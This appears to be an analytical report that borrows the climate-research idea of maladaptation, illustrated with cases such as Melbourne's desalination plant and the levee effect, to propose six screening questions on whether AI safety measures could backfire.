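# Screening AI safety measures for harm: lessons from climate maladaptation

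## AI safety measures and the idea of maladaptation

An AI safety measure is any technical method, company policy, law or agreement adopted to reduce risk from artificial intelligence. Examples range from training a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb to a treaty between states. Such measures can fail, and they can also backfire. For example, a company that trusts its safety test may release a system it would otherwise have kept back. Climate researchers have studied this kind of backfiring since the 1990s. They use the term maladaptation for an action that aims to reduce vulnerability to climate change but increases it instead, either for the people it was meant to protect or for others. They have collected cases from farms, coasts and cities, and some have used those cases to develop checks that planners can run before committing money.

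### Risks from AI and the measures against them

Discussion of catastrophic AI risk centres on three outcomes. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop them. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to do large-scale harm, for example by shutting down a power grid or making a biological weapon. The third is a seizure of power. A small group might use AI to take over a state without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past coups needed.

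The evidence on these dangers is uneven. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an international expert report, found that misuse already does considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger catastrophic outcomes such as loss of control remain poorly understood. Evaluators therefore cannot judge a measure against loss of control by counting accidents before and after its introduction, as they might with a speed limit.

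AI safety measures fall into roughly six kinds. Training methods change the model itself. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and some have tried "unlearning", which removes particular knowledge, such as parts of virology. Evaluations measure what a model can do, usually before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests new models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Access limits restrict who can use a model and how. A company may keep the trained parameters private and offer its model only through an online interface, so that it can filter requests and cut off abusers. Company frameworks set out in advance what a developer will do as its models grow more dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to levels of capability. Laws are the fifth kind. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose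 models to assess and reduce serious risks. International agreements are the rarest kind. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy.

These measures act at different points between the making of a model and the harm it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides that path into five steps: development of a capability, its diffusion to users, a potentially harmful use, an initial harm, and the wider impact. In the paper's running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, gets into its systems and sells its secrets to a foreign state. Society can step in early by changing which capabilities developers build or who gets access to them, which the paper calls capability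 modification. Or it can take the capability and its spread as given and reduce the resulting harm, which the paper calls adaptation. The manufacturer can adapt by hiding its employees' contact details, training them to spot fraudulent emails, letting very few people open sensitive files, and planting false documents among the real ones so that a theft is worth less.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because the cost of training AI models is falling. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By early 2025, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As costs fall, rules that bind only a few developers cover less and less of the field, and rules that bind everybody would eventually apply to individual citizens.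 Bernardi and colleagues would keep capability modification but not rely on it alone. Most of the six kinds of measure mainly modify capabilities, though a law can act on capability, for example by requiring tests before release, or on use, for example by banning election interference.

Bernardi and colleagues point out that climate policy has the same division. Mitigation cuts greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. Maladaptation is a concept about adaptation, but much AI safety work looks more like mitigation. Whether the concept also applies to that work depends on what climate researchers mean by risk.

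### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines adaptation as the process of adjusting to the climate and its effects to limit harm or exploit opportunities (*Annex I*, the glossary to its latest synthesis report). For example, *Maladaptation* (Schipper, 2020) reports that families in flood-prone areas of Bangladesh kept losing their chickens when the water rose, and many now keep ducks, which can swim.

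The flood is the hazard, a potentially damaging event that can vary in frequency and severity. Exposure is the presence of people, houses and poultry in the area that floods. Vulnerability is how badly they would suffer in a flood. Swapping chickens for ducks lowers vulnerability without changing the hazard or exposure. Moving to higher ground lowers a family's exposure. An embankment lowers the hazard on the land behind it by making floods there rarer. Vulnerability has social causes as well as physical ones. Schipper cites research on Bangladeshi women who were in more danger than their husbands from the same flood, because custom forbade them to leave home without a male relative and they could not escape to higher ground.

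Risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, and these can move in opposite directions. In *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) warn IPCC authors against speaking of rising flood risk when they have looked only at the frequency of floods, because damage can fall while floods become more common if people reduce their exposure or vulnerability enough. The hazard can also fall while exposure grows, as when a new embankment draws people onto the land behind it (the levee effect). Overall risk may then rise or fall.

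The three terms apply fairly easily to AI. A model that can break into computer networks is a hazard, the hospitals whose networks it could reach are exposed, and a hospital that has no paper forms to fall back on is more vulnerable than one that has kept them.

Reisinger and colleagues also settle the question about mitigation, at least on the IPCC's terms, because their guidance extends the concept of risk from the effects of climate change to human responses to it. A response creates risk if it may fail to achieve its purpose or may do harm elsewhere. They apply this to both mitigation and adaptation, and for adaptation they link it closely to maladaptation. This sets a precedent for asking what danger any response adds, whether it counts as mitigation or adaptation. They caution that the scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally fit such risks, because the climate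 may play no direct part in the harm. Similarly, an analyst of AI safety measures should expect that some of the harm a measure does will not involve an AI system.

### How the definition changed

Biologists probably used the word maladaptation first. They used it for species that suited the environment of earlier generations but no longer suited their own, according to *Addressing the risk of maladaptation to climate change* (Magnan, Schipper and colleagues, 2016). Climate researchers began using it in the 1990s for policies that left people more vulnerable or had side effects as serious as the climate effects the policies prevented.

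In its *Glossary of Terms* (2001), the IPCC defined maladaptation both as any "changes in natural or human systems that inadvertently increase vulnerability" to the climate and as an adaptation that "does not succeed in reducing vulnerability but increases it instead". The first definition includes a suburb built on a floodplain by people who never considered the climate, while the second requires an attempt to adapt. Neither specifies who must be harmed, where, or how soon. Magnan and colleagues interpret the two definitions as a sign that the IPCC was undecided.

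Barnett and O'Neill (2010), in *Maladaptation*, modified the narrow reading. They defined maladaptation as action taken "ostensibly to avoid or reduce vulnerability to climate change" that harms, or makes more vulnerable, "other systems, sectors or social groups". Under this definition, only the professed purpose of an action matters. The harm no longer has to be increased vulnerability and can be any adverse impact, but it must fall on others. They also identified five types of maladaptation, ranging from higher emissions to narrower choices for later generations, and judged each relative to the alternatives.

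Magnan and colleagues thought the definition by Juhola and colleagues (2016) was the most comprehensive available. It keeps the requirement of an intentional adaptation measure but drops the restriction on who is harmed. The measure may increase vulnerability for "the targeted and/or external actor(s)", and it may also erode the preconditions for sustainable development. In *Maladaptation in Nordic agriculture*, which Juhola co-authored, Neset, Wiréhn and colleagues (2019) applied this definition to farms in Sweden and Finland. They sorted bad outcomes by whether vulnerability rebounded on the farmer, shifted to other people or sectors, or damaged common resources such as water.

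### Does harm to the protected group count?

The main problem with Barnett and O'Neill's definition was the word "other". Taken literally, it excludes a sea wall that leaves the people behind it worse off, which to many readers is the clearest example of maladaptation. Magnan and colleagues called the definition "somewhat incomplete and problematic" for this reason, and noted that some harm to people downstream may be unavoidable in any project. Barnett and O'Neill did not strictly follow the restriction themselves. Their main case was a desalination plant and a pipeline for Melbourne, and they objected in part because poorer households would bear a disproportionate share of the cost through higher water bills, even though those households were part of the public whose water supply the projects were meant to secure.

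Schipper, by contrast, favors a narrower meaning. According to her, the most accepted meaning of maladaptation is the rebound, where a strategy makes its own intended beneficiaries more vulnerable. She wants to keep the focus on this harm because she thinks it should be completely preventable. Researchers also apply the word to shifted vulnerability, as when farmers upstream draw more water for irrigation and leave less for those downstream, and to side effects with no link to the climate. In Peru, for example, an adaptation project gave women small loans to start businesses, and domestic violence rose dramatically because men were jealous of the women's success. Schipper does not play down the harm, but she argues that if every bad outcome is called maladaptation, the word no longer helps anyone understand what makes people vulnerable to the climate.

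Her worry about dilution is reasonable, but it doesn't justify excluding harm to outsiders. A planner who counted only the intended beneficiaries would approve a scheme that protected them by pushing the flood onto the next village. Most later definitions are more inclusive. The IPCC's current glossary covers increased or shifted vulnerability, more unequal outcomes and lower welfare, now or in the future. In *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?*, Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren (2025) reviewed 86 documents, found no universally accepted definition, and proposed one that covers targeted and non-targeted groups, as well as risks unrelated to the climate.

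Only the inclusive reading works for AI. A national law may protect a country's residents but push risky development abroad, and a model built abroad can still harm those residents. The protected group and the group that bears the displaced risk overlap too much to count harm to only one of them. But the inclusive reading then needs another safeguard against the dilution Schipper warns of, and the obvious one is to be strict about what sort of harm counts as maladaptation.

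### Failed, costly and maladaptive measures

A safety measure can fail without leaving anyone at greater risk. Barnett and O'Neill made this distinction for climate policy, reserving the word maladaptation for actions that increase vulnerability. Suppose a developer adds a filter to block requests for help with cyberattacks, and attackers get round it within a day. The filter has simply failed if no one changed their behaviour because of it, but it has raised the risk if the developer trusted it enough to release a more dangerous model.

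Higuera Roa and colleagues distinguish maladaptation from a further category, "simulated adaptation", which covers actions that give a false sense of security without reducing vulnerability or building resilience. This distinction seems hard to maintain, because people who feel safe tend to act on that feeling, which may leave somebody in more danger than before.

Removing virology from a model's knowledge makes it less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease, as Bernardi and colleagues observe. Reisinger and colleagues would call such a harm a trade-off if it is certain and a risk if it may or may not happen. Their example of a trade-off is air conditioning, which is bound to increase demand for electricity. The trade-off may or may not be worth accepting, but it does not by itself make the measure maladaptive. The measure would be maladaptive if the lost research increased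 the world's exposure to epidemics by more than the measure reduced the threat from bioterrorists. Climate researchers have not always been this strict. Neset and colleagues identified higher costs to the farmer as the most frequent maladaptive outcome on Nordic farms, though they conceded that whether to count it depends on how long one waits for the investment to pay off.

An AI safety measure is maladaptive if it leaves overall risk higher than a realistic alternative would. Higuera Roa and colleagues, following earlier work, hold that nobody should label a decision maladaptive if it was the least harmful course available, even if risk rose slightly. They also treat inaction as a decision that may be right or maladaptive, so the concept does not give inaction an advantage. Hasty labels can also be wrong. Barnett and O'Neill cite a caution from Agrawal and Perrin (2009) that researchers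 had often classed herders' migration during drought as maladaptive, when closer study showed it to be a rational and long-established way of keeping a livelihood.

### Why compare AI with climate

The main reason to draw on climate adaptation is that it has a longer record than AI safety. Researchers have visited adaptation projects some years later and asked the people living with the results what went wrong. People are adopting AI safety measures faster than anyone can learn how they turn out, and the means of learning are weak. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

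In both fields, people must also choose protections before they know how the danger will develop, and those protections change how the people around them behave. Magnan and colleagues argue that planners should look for maladaptation before a project starts, while they can still change the design. Schipper is more cautious about how much planners can foresee. She writes that researchers cannot yet tell with certainty when a strategy is heading for maladaptation, though they have enough experience to recognise designs and settings that make it more likely.

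## How protective measures have backfired in climate adaptation

In October 2009, Barnett and O'Neill judged Melbourne's desalination plant and pipeline maladaptive before either had started operating. The city has since had some very wet years and a new drought, so anyone can now check that judgment against what happened.

### Melbourne's desalination plant and pipeline

By 2009 Melbourne had not had a year of average rainfall since late 1996, and its reservoirs had averaged less than 30 per cent full since March 2008. The state government of Victoria had declared a water crisis in 2007 and announced a desalination plant and a pipeline. The plant, near the coastal town of Wonthaggi, would produce up to 150 billion litres of drinking water a year. The Sugarloaf Pipeline would bring another 75 billion litres a year from irrigation districts in the north. Together they would cost at least A$4.25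 billion, which customers would pay for through water price rises of about 11 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013.

Barnett and O'Neill expected the plant's operation to emit more than 900,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. It would occupy thirteen sites significant to the Bunurong, an Aboriginal community that vehemently opposed it, and the pipeline would reduce flows in the Murray River, which was already in a critical state. They also feared that Melburnians would drop the habits they had acquired in the drought, such as taking shorter showers and collecting rainwater, once the government had taken over responsibility for supply. There were also cheaper options. Treating wastewater to the highest standard and pumping it into the reservoirs would yield 42 per cent more water than the plant and pipeline together, at 60 per cent of the cost.

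The wastewater figure came from a 2003 state green paper, four years older than the schemes it was compared with. The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, found in *Australia's Urban Water Sector* (2011) that governments had ruled out planned use of recycled water for drinking because communities objected, even though health experts considered it safe. So the cheapest alternative on paper may not have been realistic. Rainwater tanks, which Barnett and O'Neill also recommended, look worse in the Commission's report, which cites a 2005 study of Melbourne's subsidies. The study put the cost of tanks at A$9,069 per million litres saved, when piped water cost between A$750 and A$1,300.

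The Productivity Commission still agreed with much of the complaint. It concluded that Australian cities could have built many of their new desalination plants later or smaller, or used cheaper sources instead. In its modelling, the extra cost for Melbourne and Perth together was A$3.2 billion to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. But one of those cheaper sources was water bought from farmers, which the pipeline could have carried. The Commission therefore thought the mistake was leaving the pipeline idle, at a cost of about A$312 million over 20 years, whereas Barnett and O'Neill thought it was a mistake to build it.

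### What later droughts showed

Builders finished Victoria's desalination plant in 2012, after the drought had broken, and the state ordered no water from it until the 2016–17 financial year. Customers still paid for the plant, because part of each contract payment is due even if the state orders nothing. *Victorian Desalination Project*, a 2015 Victorian Government factsheet, gives a construction cost of A$3.5 billion and a maximum cost of A$5.7 billion, in 2009 values, over a contract that runs until 2039.

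The criticisms of Melbourne's desalination plant look weaker now. Melbourne Water's *2026/27 Desalinated Water Order Advice* (2026), written by the public body that runs the reservoirs, records 505 billion litres of desalinated water delivered between 2017 and January 2026. Storages rose from 49.6 per cent in May 2019 to nearly full at the start of 2024, helped by four years of good river flows. They then fell by about 17 percentage points in the twelve months to September 2025, the steepest annual drop since the drought that prompted the plant. The Victorian Government ordered the maximum of 150 billion litres for 2026–27 and had deliveries start a month early. The reservoirs gained 106 billion litres over the winter of 2026, and according to Eco News' *Melbourne's Annual Water Outlook* (2026), more than a third of that was desalinated. The Victorian Government (2026) reports that they were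 72 per cent full on 1 December. Despite a strong El Niño, Melbourne had only its permanent water-saving rules in force.

At a budget hearing of the Parliament of Victoria (2026) in May, the government said that without the desalination plant, Melbourne's water supplies would already be at critical levels. Storages then stood at 64 per cent, and the plant had contributed the equivalent of 27.9 per cent of capacity. Subtracting the plant's contribution leaves about 36 per cent, well below the 45 per cent at which Melbourne's critical zone begins. But this assumes that all the desalinated water was still in storage, and in the wet years some of it took up room that rainwater could have filled. Without the plant, the city would also have restricted water use sooner or built something else.

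Melbourne Water's own modelling gives a more modest picture. The utility ran 112 sequences of river flows for each possible order size. With no desalinated water in 2026–27, 64 per cent of the sequences left the reservoirs below 75 per cent full in November 2027, compared with 27 per cent with the maximum order. In either case, the reservoirs fell to the critical zone in hardly any sequence, provided the city could order more water in later years, so for now the plant mainly adds to the reserve.

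The other predictions were not especially accurate either. The emissions forecast was for a plant working at or near full capacity, but this one has delivered about a third of its capacity since the first order. The contract also included enough renewable energy to offset all the power used in operation, according to the trade magazine WaterWorld. Barnett and O'Neill knew of this plan and objected that the same renewable energy could have replaced dirtier power elsewhere, which is still a valid objection. Residents used 160 litres a day each in 2014–15, 169 in 2024–25 and about 159 in the year to September 2026. Those figures don't suggest that people stopped trying to save water, though nobody knows how much they would have used without the plant.

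The pipeline has done worse. It is kept full for local firefighters, but Melbourne Water may use it to supply the city only if storages are below 30 per cent on 30 November. In *Community group demands revival of mothballed North–South Pipeline*, Wardley (2026) puts its cost at A$800 million and quotes a campaigner who says it has never been used. But an idle pipeline leaves nobody more exposed to drought, so it is better described as a costly failure than as maladaptation.

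Barnett and O'Neill supported their warning about inflexible infrastructure with the example of a desalination plant in Santa Barbara, California. It cost US$34 million in 1990 and then, they wrote, stood unused because of ample rain. They suspected that the city maintained it only because it had already spent the money. The city restarted the plant in May 2017 for US$72 million, according to KEYT's *Residents tour Santa Barbara's desalination plant* (2018). The City of Santa Barbara's *Water Supply Management Report* (2026) shows that the plant provided 17 per cent of the city's water in the year to September 2025, and ranks expanding it as the best new source of supply. Desalination has proved useful there, but the original investment is harder to defend, since the restart cost about twice as much as the first construction, before adjusting for inflation.

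Melbourne's plant now looks like expensive insurance, and it was perhaps built too early and too large. The later drought weakened the charge of maladaptation more than it weakened the Productivity Commission's objection, because the plant has lowered the risk it was meant to lower. It remains unknown whether a recycling scheme would have lowered that risk more cheaply, because Melbourne never built one on that scale. Barnett and O'Neill chose the case to illustrate their typology, so it could not show how often such projects go wrong.

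### The levee effect

Flood protection can increase losses even when it is well designed. An embankment, or levee, keeps out small, frequent floods, and people build on the safer land behind it. After some years without a flood, fewer of them keep a boat, raise their floors or know where to go when the water comes. But every levee has a limit, and eventually a flood goes over it or breaks through. The water then reaches more people and property than it would have before the levee was built, and those people are less prepared. Researchers call this the levee effect or the safe development paradox.

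Whether a levee raises or lowers the average flood loss depends on how much people build behind it. Suppose a town floods once every ten years and loses $10 million each time, an average of $1 million a year. A levee that stops all but the once-in-a-century flood cuts the average to $100,000 a year if nothing else changes. If property behind the levee then grows twentyfold, each flood causes $200 million in losses and the average rises to $2 million a year. The break-even point is tenfold growth, because the levee makes floods ten times rarer. Below that, the levee still reduces the average loss, but every new house adds to the damage when a flood does get through. This calculation leaves out what people gain from living on the land and the dangers they would have faced elsewhere.

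The easiest effect to measure is the growth in settlement that follows protection. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, compared urban growth on levee-protected floodplains across the contiguous United States with growth in the surrounding counties. After levee construction, growth sped up by 62 per cent on the floodplains and by 29 per cent in the counties. The comparison matters because governments tend to build levees where towns are already growing. It does not fully correct for this, since a town may ask for a levee because it already plans to build on that floodplain. The figures also measure only exposure, not whether flood losses rose.

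*The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2020) compares population density and flood deaths in two urban and two rural areas. The government built a levee on only the right bank of the river in the 1960s and has maintained it properly only in some places, so neighbouring areas have had different levels of protection for decades. Population density had increased more in the better-protected areas. In the 2017 floods, death rates were lower in the areas with less protection. This fits the levee effect, including the idea that protected people become less prepared. But the study compares death rates in only four areas during one year's floods, and the areas differed in more than their levees. The comparison also leaves out the floods that the levee kept out in other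 years.

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress authorised a new system of levees. *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (Burby, 2006) reports that 79 per cent of the project's expected benefits were to come from new development that the levees would make possible. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city. Magnan and colleagues cite the disaster as a notable demonstration of the paradox that protection can increase losses by encouraging settlement. The evidence linking levees to new housing is unusually strong here, because that link was part of the economic case for building them. The case that the new housing made the disaster worse is weaker. Some of the floodwalls gave way before the water reached their design height, so bad engineering explains part of the loss, and sound walls might have kept many of the new houses dry.

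People can respond to insurance in the same way. Schipper describes research on farmers insured against bad weather, who shifted from drought-resistant food crops and techniques for keeping moisture in the soil to the cash crops their policy covered. They also lost touch with the neighbours and networks through whom they had shared knowledge about risk. These changes left them dependent on the insurance. However, an insured farmer may well be better off in most years, and the harm arises only if the insurer withdraws or pays too little.

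Some of the best-known examples of protective measures backfiring are still forecasts. In south-west Bangladesh, lenders and the government put US$160 million into roads, bridges, markets and cyclone shelters to benefit some 3.5 million people. Magnan and colleagues accept that the project should reduce the present danger from storms, but they worry that it will also encourage people to stay on, or even move to, a coast from which rising seas could displace some 35 million people by 2050. They don't report that anyone has stayed or moved because of the project.

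Hulhumalé, an artificial island in the Maldives, is similarly hard to judge. The government built it two metres above sea level, surrounded it with coastal defences, and expects a third to a half of the country's population to live there by 2050. Dredging for the island badly damaged the nearby reefs, but people who move there leave islands that are more exposed and relieve pressure on the outer atolls. Magnan and colleagues decline to call the project a success or a failure. That seems right, because it puts many more people behind one set of defences, but they were not safe where they lived before.

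### Harm moved to other people

Seawalls in Fiji stopped stormwater from draining away and left the nearby residents they were built to protect more exposed to hazards, according to a study that Schipper summarises. The walls also changed where sediment settled along the coast, which made other people more vulnerable.

At Leisure Bay in Cape Town, winter storms were eroding the gardens of houses close to the shore. In the early 2000s the owners' association paid for sandbags along the bank. Magnan and colleagues report that the bay lost beach and, with it, tourism income, and that the houses lost value. The bags also broke down in sunlight and shed strands of plastic. The paper gives no measurements, and because the coast was already eroding, some of the beach might have disappeared without the sandbags, but the plastic could only have come from them.

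Measures other than flood defences can also shift flooding to new places. During a drought in 2010, farmers in Nepal dug ponds in a dry riverbed and pumped the water to their fields. When the rains returned, the river followed a different course through the altered bed and flooded large areas that had not flooded before.

Flood control in Bangladesh harmed people who depended on the floods. It removed floodplains where people had found food and earned money, and the soil lost the nutrients that floodwater used to bring. Schipper reports that landless women suffered most, because they had gathered food and things to sell from the floodplains. A planner who counted only damaged houses and crops would have missed this loss.

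Measures to limit climate change can backfire too. Schipper also describes a forestry project in Cambodia, set up to earn carbon credits, that replaced varied natural forest with acacia plantations. Residents could no longer use the forest as they had. The project employed many of them for a time, but when the work ended they did not know how they would make a living.

These accounts are good evidence that protective measures can cause harm in these ways, and in several the mechanism is plain, as when a wall stops water from draining. But they don't establish how often this happens. Magnan and colleagues' case studies came from a three-day workshop, where most participants brought a case they considered representative of maladaptation. Schipper also chose her examples to illustrate maladaptation. Neither set includes projects chosen without regard to outcome, so nobody can calculate a failure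 rate from them. The summaries also don't compare the affected places with similar places that had no project.

### When the better-off capture the benefits

Afar, a dry region of north-eastern Ethiopia, has about 1.4 million inhabitants, more than 80 per cent of whom live from herding. In a drought, herders need reserve pastures and the freedom to move. Since 2010, regional adaptation policy has promoted irrigated farming and other work outside herding. Magnan and colleagues report that some influential people then took up irrigated farming, and drought pastures became private fields. Some herders travelled further for grazing, which at times worsened conflicts with other groups, and many others gave up herding for petty trade or making charcoal. The new farms were also unreliable in a variable climate.

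Adaptation policy was not the only reason the herders lost pasture. Sugar cane plantations had been taking over grazing land for decades, and the government wanted herders to settle in any case. The criticism is that the policy gave an existing programme a new justification and more support. This is plausible, but the case does not show how much pasture the herders would have lost without the policy.

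*Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries* (Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published research on internationally funded projects and found that some had reinforced people's vulnerability, shifted it to others or created new kinds. It traced these results to four mechanisms. Planners often had a shallow understanding of why people were vulnerable, and some groups had much more say than others in designing and running a project. Agencies fitted adaptation into their existing development plans, and few people asked who had decided what would count as success.

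Afar fits at least two of these mechanisms. Officials treated drought as the main problem, although herders were also suffering from conflict and the loss of land, and they chose a solution the state already favoured, irrigated farming. The mechanisms also help explain how capture can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a project offers improved irrigation to farmers who attend its meetings. Landowners can use the offer, and they have the time and standing to make themselves heard. Farm labourers without land get nothing, and may lose the common land where they kept animals. Evaluators who measure success by hectares under irrigation will still judge the project successful.

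The review covers more places than any single case study, so the mechanisms it describes are less likely to be peculiar to one village or agency. Like the smaller collections, it is limited to what researchers chose to study and publish, and they are less likely to write a critical study of an uneventful project that helped the poor than of one that helped the local elite. The review supports the claim that capture recurs in many settings, but it does not show that most adaptation projects make people worse off.

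### Protection that worked

Many of these cautionary examples come from Bangladesh, but the country also has one of the major successes of adaptation. A cyclone in 1970 killed about 500,000 people there, while one in 2007 killed 4,234. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque, Hashizume and colleagues, 2012) attributes the decline to early warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, coastal embankments, replanted forests and greater public awareness.

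The fall in deaths of more than a hundredfold is too large to attribute to luck with the tides, and it is easy to see how a warning and a nearby shelter save lives. But comparing two storms can't show exactly how much of the fall was due to these measures, because cyclones differ in strength, in where they come ashore and in whether they arrive at high tide, and the country changed in many other ways over those 37 years. Each measure's contribution is also hard to separate, because the country introduced them together.

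Families who rely on the shelters also have to listen for warnings and leave home, so each storm reminds them of the danger, whereas families behind a levee can stay at home and forget about the river. These reminders may make complacency less likely, although a false alarm could have the opposite effect. The concern about the coast's long-term future remains, since people who survive cyclones may stay in places the sea will later force them to leave. Counting that as maladaptation would require showing that, without the shelters, those people would have moved somewhere safer before the next great storm.

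## From climate screening frameworks to six questions for AI

Climate researchers have drawn up checklists for planners. Some classify harms by type, others by who suffers them, and the most ambitious one scores each kind of measure.

### Types of harm and where to look for them

Barnett and O'Neill list five types of maladaptation. They count an action as maladaptive if, relative to the alternatives, it:

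1. increases greenhouse gas emissions;
2. disproportionately burdens the most vulnerable people;
3. has high opportunity costs;
4. reduces the incentive to adapt; or
5. sets a path that limits the choices of future generations.

Higher emissions are on the list because they worsen the hazards that people are adapting to. Air conditioning protects people from a heatwave, but generating the electricity for it can make later heatwaves worse. A project can weaken the incentive to adapt by making people depend on others unnecessarily, rewarding lobbying, or penalising those who acted early, such as a household that bought a rainwater tank and must now help pay for a desalination plant. A path that limits later choices is a form of lock-in, a commitment that becomes hard to reverse when circumstances change.

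Juhola and colleagues (2016) use the three types of maladaptation that the study of Nordic farms was based on: rebounding vulnerability, shifting vulnerability, and eroded sustainable development (damage to the conditions a whole society relies on). Atteridge and Remling (2017), in *Is adaptation reducing vulnerability or redistributing it?*, suggest that adaptation may well shift risk as globalisation ties distant people and places more closely.

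Magnan and colleagues offer four dimensions to examine: process, multiple drivers, temporal scales and spatial scales. Maladaptation is a process that develops as a project goes on, so a single check at the end may miss it. People are usually vulnerable for several reasons at once, such as conflict and poverty, and a project that addresses one driver may worsen another. The temporal and spatial scales matter because harm can appear years after the benefit, or in a different place.

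Planners can reach different conclusions about the same project depending on which list they use. Higuera Roa and colleagues describe forests planted around the Mediterranean to cope with droughts and floods. People later left the countryside and the woods went untended, which raised the risk of wildfire. A planner who used only Barnett and O'Neill's five types could easily have approved the planting, because none of the types covers a measure that creates a new hazard. Looking for multiple drivers might have led the planner to ask who would look after the trees.

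Higuera Roa and colleagues fill this gap by listing the mechanisms through which a measure can raise risk. It can increase exposure, make people or ecosystems more sensitive to a shock, reduce their capacity to adjust, make a hazard more likely or severe, or introduce a new risk. They build these mechanisms into a five-step procedure. The planner maps everything the measure is connected to, lists possible adverse effects, looks for their causes, judges whether the measure is maladaptive compared with other options, including inaction, and, if necessary, redesigns it and starts again. In their worked example, an imaginary coastal defence on an island, the planners find through mapping that it would disturb currents and sediment, which would harm reefs, fisheries and neighbouring islands. They redesign it with permeable walls and artificial reefs, and restore the dunes and mangroves.

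### Scoring measures on a continuum

In *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023) assess where each kind of measure falls on a scale from successful adaptation to maladaptation. They reject the idea that a measure is either one or the other.

Reckien and colleagues first estimate how many people a kind of measure could help, from a handful in one case study to more than five billion. They then score its effects on six criteria. Three concern whole systems (ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, and the potential for systemic change), and three concern equity for low-income populations, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. A score of 1 means a negative effect, 2 a neutral effect, 3 a smaller benefit, and 4 a larger one. The evidence comes from case studies in a collection of 2,032 articles on adaptation around the world.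 They average the case scores for each criterion, then average across the criteria with equal weights, which creates its own problems.

The 24 kinds of measure averaged 2.3, which means documented adaptation did slightly more good than harm. Healthier diets and less food waste scored highest, at 3.2. Nature restoration and social safety nets both scored 2.8. Insurance scored only 1.4, largely because it often excludes poorer people and encourages everyone else to carry on as before. Coastal infrastructure such as sea walls scored lowest, at 1.0. In Colombia, for example, 1,484 hard structures, built mostly to protect tourist areas, caused substantial erosion.

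Reckien and colleagues write that no option is at either end of the scale, which seems inconsistent with a score of 1.0. They also report that individual projects varied, and that some flood defences in low-income communities did better than the average.

None of the six criteria measures how much flood damage a sea wall prevents, so a score of 1.0 also doesn't mean that sea walls put people in more danger overall. The criterion for systemic change counts against a wall that keeps things as they are, which is what most people want from a sea wall. The low score is better evidence of harmful side effects and of a tendency to protect wealthy areas first. Anyone adapting this framework to AI would need to add a criterion for how much harm a safety measure prevents.

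Public bodies are working on similar assessments. The *Technical Paper on Maladaptation* (2025) from the EPA Interest Group Climate Change Adaptation, a group of European environment agencies, proposes general assessment criteria and illustrates maladaptation with case studies.

### Whether the screens predict harm

To find out whether a screen works, researchers would have to score a set of projects before the projects began, keep the scores unchanged, and compare them with the results years later. The set would have to include projects that scored well, since otherwise they couldn't tell whether the screen separates good projects from bad ones.

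None of these frameworks rests on such a test. Barnett and O'Neill wrote that Melbourne might have avoided its desalination plant and pipeline if planners had applied the five criteria, but they introduced the criteria and judged the projects in the same short paper. Later evidence on that judgment was mixed, since the plant proved useful in the next drought. Higuera Roa and colleagues demonstrate their full procedure only on the imaginary island and cite other researchers' studies for real examples of its steps. Reckien and colleagues scored measures that other researchers had already written up. Their recommendation that funders apply the criteria before paying for a project is sensible but untested. The question is still open, and the European Commission's 2027 research call, *Understanding and avoiding maladaptation to climate change*, offers EU funding to study it.

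Screening can also raise false alarms. According to Reckien and colleagues, all 24 options had some detrimental side effect. A planner who rejected every measure that scored badly on even one criterion would have rejected them all, including social safety nets. So a bad answer to one question is a reason to investigate an AI safety measure further, and perhaps redesign it, but isn't enough to reject it.

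The case for using a checklist anyway is fairly modest. Barnett and O'Neill say each of their types of maladaptation implies a question that diligent policymakers could investigate before they commit resources. Investigating these questions costs little compared with building a desalination plant, and it may reveal a harm that nobody had considered. Users should expect no more than this from the AI version until somebody tests it.

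### Six questions about an AI safety measure

A screening question is one that a decision-maker asks about a safety measure before adopting it. The table below lists six, each with the climate work behind it and an invented example from AI.

| Screening question | Climate source | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure increase the danger itself? | Higher emissions (Barnett and O'Neill); more likely or severe hazards (Higuera Roa and colleagues) | A method for making models more obedient also makes them more capable |
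| Do developers and users take more risk because of it? | The levee effect, or safe development paradox (Magnan and colleagues) | A company installs a good monitoring system and then gives its model access to more of its network |
| Does the measure make AI seem safer than it is? | Simulated adaptation (Higuera Roa and colleagues) | A hospital buys a system because it passed an undemanding test |
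| Does the measure move risky development elsewhere? | Shifting vulnerability (Juhola and colleagues); redistributed risk (Atteridge and Remling) | A developer trains its next model in a country without the rule |
| Does the measure concentrate power? | Burdens on the most vulnerable (Barnett and O'Neill); equity criteria (Reckien and colleagues) | Only the two richest companies can afford a licence |
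| Is the measure hard to reverse, or does it crowd out better ones? | Path dependence and opportunity costs (Barnett and O'Neill); temporal scales (Magnan and colleagues) | A law prescribes a test that later models make useless |

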